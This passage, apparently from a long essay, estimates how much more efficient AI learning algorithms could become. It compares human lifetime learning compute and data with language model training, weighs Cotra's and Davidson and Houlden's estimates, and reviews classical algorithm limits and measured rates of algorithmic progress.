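At equal loss, lower precision therefore saves only about 0.6 OOMs, and a developer who already uses 4-bit weights has gained most of that. Matching a 16-bit model with 1.25-bit weights takes about 3.2 times as many parameters, and so about 3.2 times as many operations per token. The average can fall below 1 bit per weight if most weights are zero, but the formula limits the saving to a factor of 4.9, however few bits each weight has. Kumar and colleagues' experience is a reason for caution, since a better format could change γ.

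Lowering precision can save only a limited amount, because each parameter starts with 16 bits. Better training reduces the number of parameters needed, and for skills such as reasoning the minimum is unknown. But that number can't keep falling for long at the pace of the densing law, which says it halves every 3.5 months. At that rate, a model with about 55,000 parameters would match today's 8-billion-parameter models in five years. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold only 14 kilobytes of facts.

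## What does the human brain show about efficient learning?

People learn to talk, reason and do skilled work from far less text than a language model reads. Some researchers take this as proof that much better learning algorithms are possible. Others think evolution has nearly perfected the brain, and expect machines to struggle to match it. Both arguments depend on how much data and computation a brain uses to learn.

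### The computation in a lifetime

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how fast a computer would need to be to do what a brain does.

Carlsmith most trusts the method of estimating the brain's computation from its working parts. A brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and a signal crosses each one roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 1e13 to 2e15 crossings a second. If a computer needs one to about fifty floating-point operations (FLOP) to imitate each crossing, the total is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second, a range he finds plausible.

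A second method takes the computation that artificial systems need to imitate a part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third derives a limit from the brain's energy supply. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, so a brain running on about 20 watts can erase at most about 7e21 bits a second. The fourth is based on how fast the brain moves information, but Carlsmith discusses it only briefly. He concludes that it is more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP per second is enough for the task, and puts the chance that it takes more than 1e21 at under 10%.

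These are estimates of what would be enough with the right software. The minimum may be much lower, because the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates the computation a person uses in learning by multiplying the brain's speed, taken as 1e15 FLOP per second, by 1e9 seconds (about 32 years), the time Cotra allows for a person to reach peak productivity. The result is 1e24 FLOP. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

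| Assumption | Lifetime learning compute |
|---|---|
| 1e15 FLOP per second for 32 years | 1e24 FLOP |
| 18 years instead of 32 | 6e23 FLOP |
| Only 16 waking hours a day | 7e23 FLOP |
| 1e13 FLOP per second | 1e22 FLOP |
| 1e17 FLOP per second | 1e26 FLOP |
| 1e21 FLOP per second | 1e30 FLOP |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the brain's speed rather than the length of childhood. Even Carlsmith's plausible range for that speed covers four orders of magnitude.

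### Why Cotra's lifetime anchor is higher

Cotra tried to forecast transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared six estimates, drawn from biology, of the computation needed to train such a system with 2020 algorithms. One of them, the lifetime anchor, assumes that training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, adjusted for how crude 2020 methods were.

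She set the correction at about 3 OOMs, which raises the estimate from 1e24 to 1e27 FLOP. She calls this choice somewhat arbitrary, but gives four reasons for a large correction:

- Models already needed far more experience than people. By her count, GPT-3 had read about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had practised for 10,000 lifetimes.
- Larger models need more data. A model that does ten times as many operations per second as a brain would therefore take about 100 times as much computation to train.
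- Human technology tends to be less efficient than its natural counterparts.
- Babies may be born with expectations about faces, objects and language that a model would first have to acquire.

Cotra then assigned zero probability to training runs below 1e23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's, and reduced the probability of those between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP. She reasoned that if such a small run were enough, some company would probably have done it already. These adjustments removed about 30% of the anchor's probability. The final median was about 1e28 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Cotra gave the hypothesis a weight of 5%.

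The 1e24 figure is an estimate of what a brain does, while 1e27 and 1e28 are guesses about what engineers would have needed in 2020.

### How far are current models from the brain?

According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). That figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

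A model trained with 1e26 FLOP used 100 times as much computation as a brain that used 1e24 FLOP. If the brain runs at 1e13 FLOP per second, the ratio rises to 10,000, and at 1e17 the two amounts are equal. The ratio is lower for models trained with less than 1e26 FLOP.

These gaps don't measure efficiency, because the model and the person don't end up equally capable. No single person can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law, medicine and chemistry, as a frontier model can, but a person can run a household, learn a trade by watching and remember what happened last year.

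The brain can also be less efficient than a language model, if efficiency is measured by computation per word. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which a person reading four words a second without sleep would need about 91,000 years to finish. In that time, a brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second would perform 2.9e27 operations, about 4,000 times the 7.2e23 used to train Llama. The person would surely learn more from the text, and the brain's clearest advantage is that it needs less data to learn.

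### Words heard and words read

Children hear about 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in their first four years, according to *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021). *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates 24 to 84 million words by age 12. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 350 million by college age, which is higher partly because it covers more years. Llama's 15 trillion training tokens are about 11.5 trillion words, or 33,000 times as many as a college-age person has encountered.

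That ratio overstates the gap for language itself, because most of Llama's text taught it things other than how English works. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tests grammar alone, by counting how often a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. A small model, Pythia-410m, was right 80.5% of the time after training on about 300 billion tokens, some 2,300 times as much text as the 100 million words a 13-year-old has encountered. But 300 billion tokens is only the amount Pythia's developers used, and a model designed for scarce data could need far less.

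The BabyLM Challenge encourages researchers to build such models by having entrants train language models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a harder track (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, reviewed the best entries and related work and found that models trained on realistic amounts of child-like text generally did worse than people on tests of grammar. So children learn more grammar than models do from a similar number of words.

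The review also found that making the data more like a child's helped little. The winner of the second challenge trained on a mixture containing only about 10% speech to children, and a winner of the third used none. Ordering text by hand from simple to complex did not reliably improve results either. Using the model's own errors to choose its training material helped more.

Bazin and colleagues argue that the contest favours the models because they typically go through their data 3 to 10 times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organisers reply that people can return to what they remember.

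The child, however, uses far more computation. A model with 100 million parameters that makes ten passes over 100 million words uses about 8e17 FLOP. In thirteen years, a brain at 1e15 FLOP per second performs about 4e23 operations, 500,000 times as many. Much of that computation is for seeing and moving, but some of the brain's data efficiency may still come from doing more computation on each word. Kim and colleagues' experiments with ensembles showed that language models can also use more computation to make up for having less data, up to a point.

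### Does sight close the gap?

Children also learn from what they see. The optic nerves carry very roughly 10 million bits a second, so a four-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has received about 8e14 bits. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama, at about 17 bits each before any compression, total 2.6e14 bits. By this count, the child has received about three times as much data as the model.

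Raw bits are a poor measure of experience, though, since one moment's view is nearly the same as the next. Children who are born blind also learn to speak fluently, so sight can't explain the whole gap in language. Sight may matter more for meaning. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months of age. With more text, the models improved acceptably at grammar, but on meaning and knowledge of the world they improved less than models trained on synthetic text. A child who hears "the cup is hot" can usually see the cup, but the transcript contains only the words.

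If sight does explain much of the difference, the remedy may be richer data, such as video, and not a better algorithm.

### Children learn faster as they grow

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, offers a different explanation. He used repeated reports from the parents of 1,841 children, aged 8 to 36 months, on which words each child could say. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow as

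(age)^κ.

If every hour of listening counted equally, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds that the child says a given word. The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across five sets of children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550, so if 0.1% of children say a word at 12 months, about 60% say it at 24 months. If κ were 1, 0.2% would say it at 24 months.

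Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard, and estimated in a comparable way that their κ was close to 1. The models' returns on new data followed the usual scaling law, while the children's returns kept improving.

Part of the children's acceleration may have little to do with learning algorithms, because memory, processing speed and the ability to pronounce words mature in these years. But children also use the words they know to work out new ones, and a learning algorithm might copy that. Large language models do something similar when they pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Frank notes that this ability typically appears only after training on far more text than a child ever receives.

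The same pattern complicates comparisons of other skills. AlphaStar practiced StarCraft for 10,000 lifetimes, far longer than the few years a teenager takes to get good at it. But the teenager already knew about maps, armies and money, while AlphaStar had no knowledge from outside the game. A model trained on a wide range of text starts with an advantage like the teenager's.

### Does the brain prove that better algorithms exist?

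The argument for better algorithms is that a person becomes a competent adult after a few hundred million words, while current methods need thousands of times as much text. The brain is a physical system, so a computer could in principle carry out the same learning procedure. Some algorithm can therefore reach human competence from as much experience as a person has, and current methods are far less efficient than they could be.

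*[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* goes further. It predicts that the brain runs a radically different learning algorithm, which gains much more from additional data and would fit in a handful of scientific papers. It also predicts that the algorithm will be running at scale within ten years of those papers becoming public. The post deliberately omits its technical reasons, and one reader who found most of it plausible gave the ten-year claim a probability well below 5%. The brain shows that a better procedure exists, but not that it is short or easy to find.

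The most serious objection is that evolution had already done a great deal of training before a baby starts to learn. Cotra estimates how much compute this took by assuming that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs perhaps 1e4 FLOP per second. With 1e21 such animals alive at a time, for 1e16 seconds since the first neurons, the total is 1e41 FLOP. If that counts as part of human learning, a 1e26 FLOP training run uses 15 OOMs less compute than human learning did.

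The usual reply is that a baby could inherit very little of this work. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, and only some of it concerns the brain. Llama 3 8B takes up 16 gigabytes, more than twenty times as much. Spread over 1e14 synapses, the whole genome would provide 0.00006 bits per synapse. That is too small to store a table of learned connection strengths, so a baby must inherit mostly general rules for growing a brain, changing it with experience, and choosing what to pay attention to.

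The earlier argument about Solomonoff induction gives an upper limit on how much such an inheritance could be worth. Over its whole training, an ideal learner without the genome's 6 billion bits would lose at most about 6 billion bits more than one that started with them, plus the bits needed to describe how cells turn a genome into a brain. Spread over Llama's 15 trillion tokens, 6 billion bits is a negligible 0.0004 bits per token. Over a student's 350 million words, it is 17 bits per word, compared with about 8 in Shannon's highest estimate for English.

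So the reply is only partly right. The genome is too small to explain why a learner should need trillions of words, but it is large enough to explain how a child manages with millions. An algorithm that started with the right 750 megabytes of information could match the child, but one that started from nothing might not, however well designed it was.

Nobody knows how to find those 750 megabytes. Cotra doubted that researchers could build a model with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Such a model would do millions of operations per parameter each second, whereas ordinary networks do between 1 and 100 per parameter for each input. She argued that if these designs worked well, researchers would already be using them to save computation. Gradient descent might also fail to find good parameter values for a model this compact.

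Developers have one advantage over evolution because they can acquire prior knowledge once and reuse it. If pretraining is the counterpart of evolution, a child's learning should be compared with what a pretrained model can learn from a new textbook or a week on the job. On that view, current models took very few resources to evolve, and how well they learn afterwards is an open question.

### Operations that are not FLOP

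Another objection is that neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so a brain has no FLOP count. This doesn't undermine Carlsmith's estimates, which are of the speed a computer would need to match the brain's performance and don't assume that the brain works like a computer. But he does assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough, and in practice memory and data transfer often limit simulations of the brain.

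AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* therefore measures communication instead, by counting how many connections in a network a machine can follow each second. It estimates that the brain can follow 18 trillion to 640 trillion. The best supercomputer on this measure at the time reached 23 trillion, so the brain was between roughly equal to it and about thirty times as powerful.

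Doubts about the unit of computation weaken any claim that people learn with less computation than machines. They don't affect the count of words people learn from, so the case for better algorithms is stronger for data than for computation.

### What the existence proof covers

Even for data efficiency, the brain is evidence only about things people can do. A student's lifetime of 350 million words contains about 2.7 billion bits, at six characters per word and Shannon's upper estimate of 1.3 bits per character. Llama 3 8B could store up to 16 billion bits of facts, at 2 bits per parameter. No learner could get that many facts from the student's words, because the words don't contain them. A system that learned exactly as a person does would still need far more text than a person to know as much as a chatbot.

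The lesson applies best to skills that depend little on stored facts, such as grammar, reasoning or learning a new game. People learn these skills from a few hundred million words plus other ordinary experience, given the brain's starting point.

### The brain as a benchmark

The opposite view is that the brain is close to the best achievable. Brains use a lot of energy, so for hundreds of millions of years natural selection has favored brains that do more with each unit of it. The human brain also looks much like a larger version of other primates' brains, with the same main parts. Defenders of this view conclude that human intelligence comes from large amounts of computation over a long childhood rather than a special trick, so machines will need similar amounts of computation.

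Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's advisers, briefly compared human inventions with their counterparts in nature. The inventions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thinks training a model is more like making something than running it, which is one reason she applies a correction of three orders of magnitude.

Progress since 2020 gives some support to the idea that machines started far behind the brain. If algorithms have improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, they gained 4.7 OOMs in six years. A 1e26 FLOP run in 2026 would then be worth about 5e30 FLOP with 2020 methods, almost 7 OOMs above the brain's 1e24. If such a run produces something about as capable as a person, 2020 methods were much further behind the brain than Cotra allowed. Developers would also have closed more than two-thirds of the gap,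 in orders of magnitude, in those six years. Her anchor was probably too optimistic about the algorithms of 2020, but it would also have been wrong to expect the gap to persist.

The case that the brain is near-optimal is strongest for energy, because using less energy helped animals survive. It is weaker for data and for the number of operations, because evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for learning subjects like chemistry from as little text as possible. Evolution also worked under constraints that don't apply to computers, so it may be possible to learn better than the brain does. A brain has to fit through the birth canal, run on food and grow from 750 megabytes of genetic instructions. Parents also can't pass on the connections their brains have learned, so every child has to learn to read from the beginning, whereas a trained network can be copied in minutes.

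## How much better than the brain could learning be?

Evolution may have left the brain well short of the best possible learner. The most detailed published estimate of the gap is in Davidson and Houlden's August 2025 paper for Forethought, the source of the 6 to 16 OOM range in the first section. They start from an AI that could replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They estimate that this AI learns 2 to 6 OOMs less efficiently than humans, and that the limit is another 4 to 10 OOMs above human efficiency.

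### From AI to the brain

The lower part of the estimate compares the compute used to train the AI with the compute used in human lifetime learning. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training takes 1e28 FLOP, which is 4 OOMs more than the human figure of about 1e24. They also assume that the trained AI gets as much useful research out of each operation as a human expert's brain does. This roughly fits their definition, in which 30 copies working at 30 times human speed replace each of 1,000 researchers, for the equivalent of 900,000 researchers. A laboratory with 1e21 FLOP per second could run the equivalent of a million brains at 1e15 FLOP per second each.

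They widen the 4 OOMs to a range of 2 to 6. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's speed, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second, produces that whole spread by itself, so the range leaves out uncertainty about the size of the training run. The run could easily be smaller, since Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP. If 1e26 FLOP turned out to be enough, the AI would be only 2 OOMs behind the brain, because developers would already be closer to the same ceiling.

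### Seven factors

Davidson and Houlden list seven ways a machine could learn better than a person, and guess a range for how much each could help.

| Factor | Reason | Gain | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | People don't live long enough to train so large a brain fully | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| Irrelevant data | An expert spends at most about 8 hours a day on focused, relevant learning | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
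| Data quality | Lessons could be far better, and could include superhuman demonstrations | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Physical constraints | Signals are slow, and synapses can respond only to what happens near them | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
| Human variation | Combining the best mutations could produce much better learners | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better learning rules | Evolution searches blindly, and the genome limits how complex a rule can be | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
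| Coordination | AIs could share their internal states instead of talking | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |

The low ends of the ranges multiply to about 7,300, or 3.9 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and the high ends to 9e13, or 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper figure to 10 OOMs because 14 seems extremely high to them and because they may have counted some gains twice.

The size of this cut is partly an accident. An earlier version of the paper gave the product of the high ends as 12 OOMs. Lukas Finnveden commented on Forethought's LessWrong post that the product was 14 OOMs, and Davidson corrected it but left the final figure at 10. This increased the allowance for double counting from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10,000 without any new argument for it.

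All seven factors are unlikely to be at their highest together, which is a separate statistical reason to lower the top of the range, but they are equally unlikely to all be at their lowest. If the factors are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range of OOMs, the total has a 90% chance of being between about 6.6 and 11.2 OOMs. The middle of that range is 8.9, compared with 7 for the published range of 4 to 10. Davidson and Houlden are therefore more cautious than their factors imply, which is reasonable if the factors overlap.

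### Is the brain undertrained?

The largest factor depends on the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 1e14 synapses as parameters and count one data point per second for 30 years, or about 1e9. That is one data point per 100,000 synapses, about two million times fewer than the rule recommends. They read a gain of more than 5 orders of magnitude from Chinchilla's chart. Tamay Besiroglu, who led the correction of the Chinchilla formula, calculated the gain properly with code and got 4.5 orders of magnitude.

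The corrected constants give a similar answer. With 1e14 parameters and 1e9 tokens, the loss from having a finite model is 0.006 nats, while the loss from limited data is about 1 nat. A better-balanced model could reach the same total loss with about 300 million parameters and 7 billion tokens. Training it would take about 1.3e19 FLOP instead of 6e23, or about 4.7 orders of magnitude less.

This result is a good reason to doubt that the formula applies to brains. A 300-million-parameter model is smaller than GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and can do very little of what an adult can. The model and the adult might still have similar losses on text, since *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do. But then equal loss doesn't mean equal ability, so a saving calculated at equal loss is not evidence about how efficiently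 a machine could learn what a person learns.

The answer also depends heavily on what counts as a data point. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) estimates that the brain has the equivalent of 10 to 30 trillion parameters, and that someone reading nonstop for 80 years would read about 10 billion tokens. Counting images gives far more data, because one image contains the equivalent of a few hundred or thousand tokens, according to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. The raw signal from the optic nerves, at 10 million bits a second, is larger still. The table applies the corrected Chinchilla formula to each count.

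| Parameters | Lifetime data | Apparent gain from better balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1e14 | 1e9 (one data point a second for 30 years) | 4.7 OOMs |
| 2e13 | 1e10 (80 years of constant reading) | 3.0 OOMs |
| 1e14 | 1e12 (one image a second, at 1,000 tokens each) | 1.7 OOMs |
| 1e14 | 6e14 (raw optic nerve signal, at 17 bits per token) | less than 0.1 OOMs |

The last row surely overstates the amount of data, because the raw signal is so repetitive. But nobody has a principled way to choose between the other rows. The Chinchilla rule can't be used to choose, because it was fitted to text tokens.

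*The scale of the brain vs machine learning* considers two explanations for why the brain has so many neurons relative to its data. Lack of data may have forced evolution to add neurons well past the efficient point, or the brain may follow a different scaling law in which data matters much less. The essay favours the second explanation, partly because evolution has kept enlarging the brain areas that process sight and sound, even though different mammals probably receive similar amounts of both. Under the Chinchilla formula, going from 1e13 to 1e14 synapses with 1e9 data points would remove less than 1% of the reducible loss, a very small gain for an organ that the essay estimates uses about a quarter of the body's energy.

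*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* suggests that people may generalise so well because they have far more parameters than data. It proposes training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, at very high learning rates, on small and carefully filtered datasets. The essay calls this speculative. Experiments by Kim and colleagues support it a little, since heavy weight decay let them keep improving results on a fixed set of text by enlarging the model. If the idea is right, a brain-like learner with fewer synapses and more experience might do worse, and the largest factor in the estimate could disappear.

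Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may have a completely different optimum, but they find it very plausible that the brain is undertrained, because no animal lives long enough to learn for thousands of years. A person who could study for 3,000 years would certainly learn more than one who studies for 30. But their argument requires the stronger claim that a brain with a hundredth of the synapses and 3,000 years of experience would outperform an ordinary adult, and there is no direct evidence for that. The other six factors together give a range of about 3 to 9 OOMs.

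### The other six factors

Two studies of data quality found gains below Davidson and Houlden's range of 3 to 300. Gu and colleagues' near-ideal weighting of training examples made training 2.41 times faster, and Kim and colleagues' best synthetic documents were worth 1.8 times as much real text. But both studies used small models and improved collections of text, whereas Davidson and Houlden compare ideal lessons with an ordinary human life.

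The estimate for human variation depends on a rough conversion between computation and IQ. Davidson and Houlden calculate that doubling the computation in lifetime learning corresponds to about 30 IQ points, so 100 points would take 3.3 doublings, or a factor of 10. The conversion may be reasonable within the range of scores that people get, but adding 100 points to a high score would go far outside that range.

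Physical constraints prevent the brain from using the same weights in several places at once, as Transformers do, and from using gradient descent. But the first hardware to run such AI will have its own constraints, such as slow access to memory, and the brain has the advantage that its hardware and software evolved together.

Multiplying the factors makes sense only if each gain would still be available after all the others, which is doubtful for several of them. Better data reduces the need for more data, so the gains from data quality and quantity overlap. The mutations that make some people better learners presumably work by improving the brain's wiring or its learning rules, which the table counts separately. Coordination is a different kind of gain, because it makes a team of AIs more capable without making any of them learn more from its training.

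### Are the other estimates independent?

Two other Forethought essays, both from March 2025, give similar totals. The essay on physical limits arrives at about 12 OOMs. It assumes that GPT-6, then hypothetical, would take 1e29 FLOP to train, which puts it 5 OOMs behind the brain. It then adds 7 OOMs, the midpoint of Davidson and Houlden's then-unpublished estimate of 4 to 10.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which Davidson also co-wrote, gives about 13 OOMs in its summary but about 12 in its main text, with 5 to match the brain and 7 beyond it.

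All three estimates assume 1e24 FLOP for a human lifetime and use the same guesses about improvements on the brain. They differ mainly in whether the training run takes 1e28 or 1e29 FLOP. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that any of them is right. If the seven factors are too high or too low, all three totals are wrong in the same direction.

### Where the ranges came from

In the discussion of Forethought's post, one reader asked why better learning rules should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 times or 3 million. The reader argued that known physical limits barely constrain the number. Davidson replied that he had interviewed various people about how learning could improve on the brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. He agreed that this factor was especially poorly grounded, since it includes every improvement not counted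 elsewhere.

More broadly, the reader objected that the paper's length and simulation would make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Davidson defended the simulation, which assumes progress stops at the total, saying it lets others see what follows from different assumptions. But he accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than his range, and added warnings about guesswork to the paper. The revised version says that some factors could plausibly exceed their upper estimates.

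Davidson also argued that the interviews were still informative because they turned up several large improvements on the brain, when they could have turned up none. The interviews do support the claim that the brain is not the best possible learner, but they give much weaker support for any particular estimate of how many orders of magnitude better learning could be.

Finnveden doubted that 14 OOMs was too high to take seriously, since the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that transistors had started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, and instead compared the brain's energy efficiency with the physical limit. At 1e15 FLOP per second and 20 watts, a brain performs about 5e13 operations per joule. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit would allow roughly 3e19 operations per joule, almost 6 OOMs more, and computers that avoid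 erasing bits could in principle go further. The brain is far from the physical limit even though natural selection strongly favored energy efficiency. This makes large gains in learning more plausible, though the limit on energy can't be converted into a limit on learning.

### More capability from the same computation

The range of 4 to 10 OOMs applies to getting more capability from a fixed amount of training computation, not to reaching the same capability with less. Davidson and Houlden's own argument against a high ceiling is that nobody has found gains in training efficiency much larger than 2 OOMs. Finnveden pointed out that researchers measured those gains at a fixed level of performance, where there is less room to improve. Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument.

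Gains in capability are harder to interpret, however. A learner 10 OOMs more efficient than the brain would achieve with 1e24 FLOP what a brain-like learner could achieve with 1e34, and no brain-like learner has ever used that much compute. Under the paper's conversion of 30 IQ points per doubling, 10 OOMs would be worth about 1,000 points, which is meaningless because IQ scores compare people with one another.

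The gain from some improvements grows with the size of the problem. Suppose an old method takes n² steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes n × log₂ n. The new method takes about 100 times fewer steps when n is 1,000, and about 50,000 times fewer when n is a million. Expressing that gain in OOMs requires choosing which problem sizes to average over, and those sizes tend to grow as computers get faster. Similarly, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was four times as large at 3e16 FLOP as at 1e15. If improvements of this kind remain to be found, the distance to the ceiling will depend on the size of the training run, so a single range such as 4 to 10 OOMs can't describe it for runs of every size.

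## Is measured algorithmic progress slowing near a limit?

Nobody can directly check an estimate of how close learning algorithms are to their efficiency limit, but a field might improve more slowly each year as it nears its limit. Classical algorithms, such as those for sorting a list or finding the shortest route, are a good test of this idea because mathematicians have proved limits for many of them.

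### Which classical algorithms are finished?

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced the history of 113 families of algorithms using 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. The algorithms in each family give exact solutions to the same problem. A new algorithm counted as an improvement only if it needed fewer steps in the worst case as inputs grew large. About half of the families had improved little or not at all. But 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because a polynomial-time algorithm replaced an exponential-time one.

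Gains were larger for larger problems. The median algorithm family improved by 6% a year for inputs of a thousand items and by 28% a year for inputs of a billion. Progress also came in rare, large jumps, whereas computer chips improved fairly smoothly. For example, one family finds which run of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest total. In 1977 the known method took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers, and by 1982 three improvements had brought this down to about n. For a million numbers, that is a trillion times fewer steps. Progress then stopped, because any method has to read all n numbers.

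About a third of the known algorithm families improved during the 1970s, but only 7% did in the 2010s. To see whether progress had slowed because researchers had already found the best algorithms, Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, looked for a proved limit for each of the 113 families. In 64% of the families, the best algorithm matched the limit up to a constant factor, and another 15% were close. This suggests that much of the slowdown occurred because researchers had already found algorithms at or near the limit.

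Algorithms for comparison sorting, which puts items in order by comparing two at a time, have nearly reached a proven limit. A list of n items has n! possible orders, and a comparison can't be guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain, so the worst case takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons. For a million items, that is 18.5 million. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, can take 500 billion. Merge sort, which dates from 1945, sorts small groups and then merges them. It takes at most 19 million comparisons, about 26,000 times fewer than bubble sort's worst case, and no later comparison method could reduce that maximum by more than 2.5%. The limit applies only to sorting by comparisons, and methods that use the digits of whole numbers can avoid it.

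Progress on a problem can also stall for decades when the best known algorithm isn't near a limit. The best exponent for matrix multiplication fell by less than 0.01 between 1990 and mid-2026, then OpenAI's October results lowered it by about 0.12. In 2025, a chart of progress would have looked almost as flat for matrix multiplication as for sorting, but only sorting had a lower bound that matched its best algorithms. The only firm limit on the matrix multiplication exponent was 2.

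Some of Liu's limits also depend on unproved assumptions. For example, the best known algorithm for finding the fewest edits that turn one text of length n into another takes about n² steps. In 2015, two teams proved that this is essentially optimal if the strong exponential time hypothesis is true. That hypothesis implies the ordinary exponential time hypothesis, which turned out to be false in October 2026, so the proof no longer establishes a limit. Liu also counts NP-hard problems as finished, but P ≠ NP would only rule out polynomial-time algorithms for them, which leaves room for large improvements.

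### How fast do learning algorithms improve?

For learning to write or program, no one has a lower bound on computation close to what current methods use, so researchers can only measure how quickly the amount needed falls. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that training a network to match AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, a reduction by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

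Estimates for language models are higher. Epoch AI reviews several, including *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the *Rosetta Stone* paper by Ho, Denain and colleagues, and 2025 estimates by Aaron Scher and by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker. The table shows the factor by which the training computation needed for a given capability falls each year.

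| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 | none given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are wide because companies rarely disclose training computation and tests become too easy before they can show a long trend. Comparing only a few models can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computation. Treating that as a month's progress would imply a factor of 244 million a year. Whitfill has also pointed out that the statistical models treat all laboratories as equally good at any given time, which could make the estimated rate far too high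 or too low.

Recent measurements show no slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models on the same held-out sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that.

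It is less clear whether progress will keep accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic's research in October 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing research probably caused most of the increase. But nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the pace doubled once at each of two companies, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. This may have happened because each company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, which it can do only once.

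These measures also combine algorithmic progress with growth in computation. Kaplan says that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish also attributes much of the recent improvement to algorithms, and believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do. Most of the 2026 Claude models had fairly modest training runs, which supports this view, but Anthropic has not published a measured rate of efficiency gain.

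A single measure can also stall while others improve. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

### Better data or better algorithms?

If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, it would have increased about a millionfold between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. Epoch AI finds this hard to explain by algorithms alone, because the two models have fairly similar designs. Much of the improvement may have come from data.

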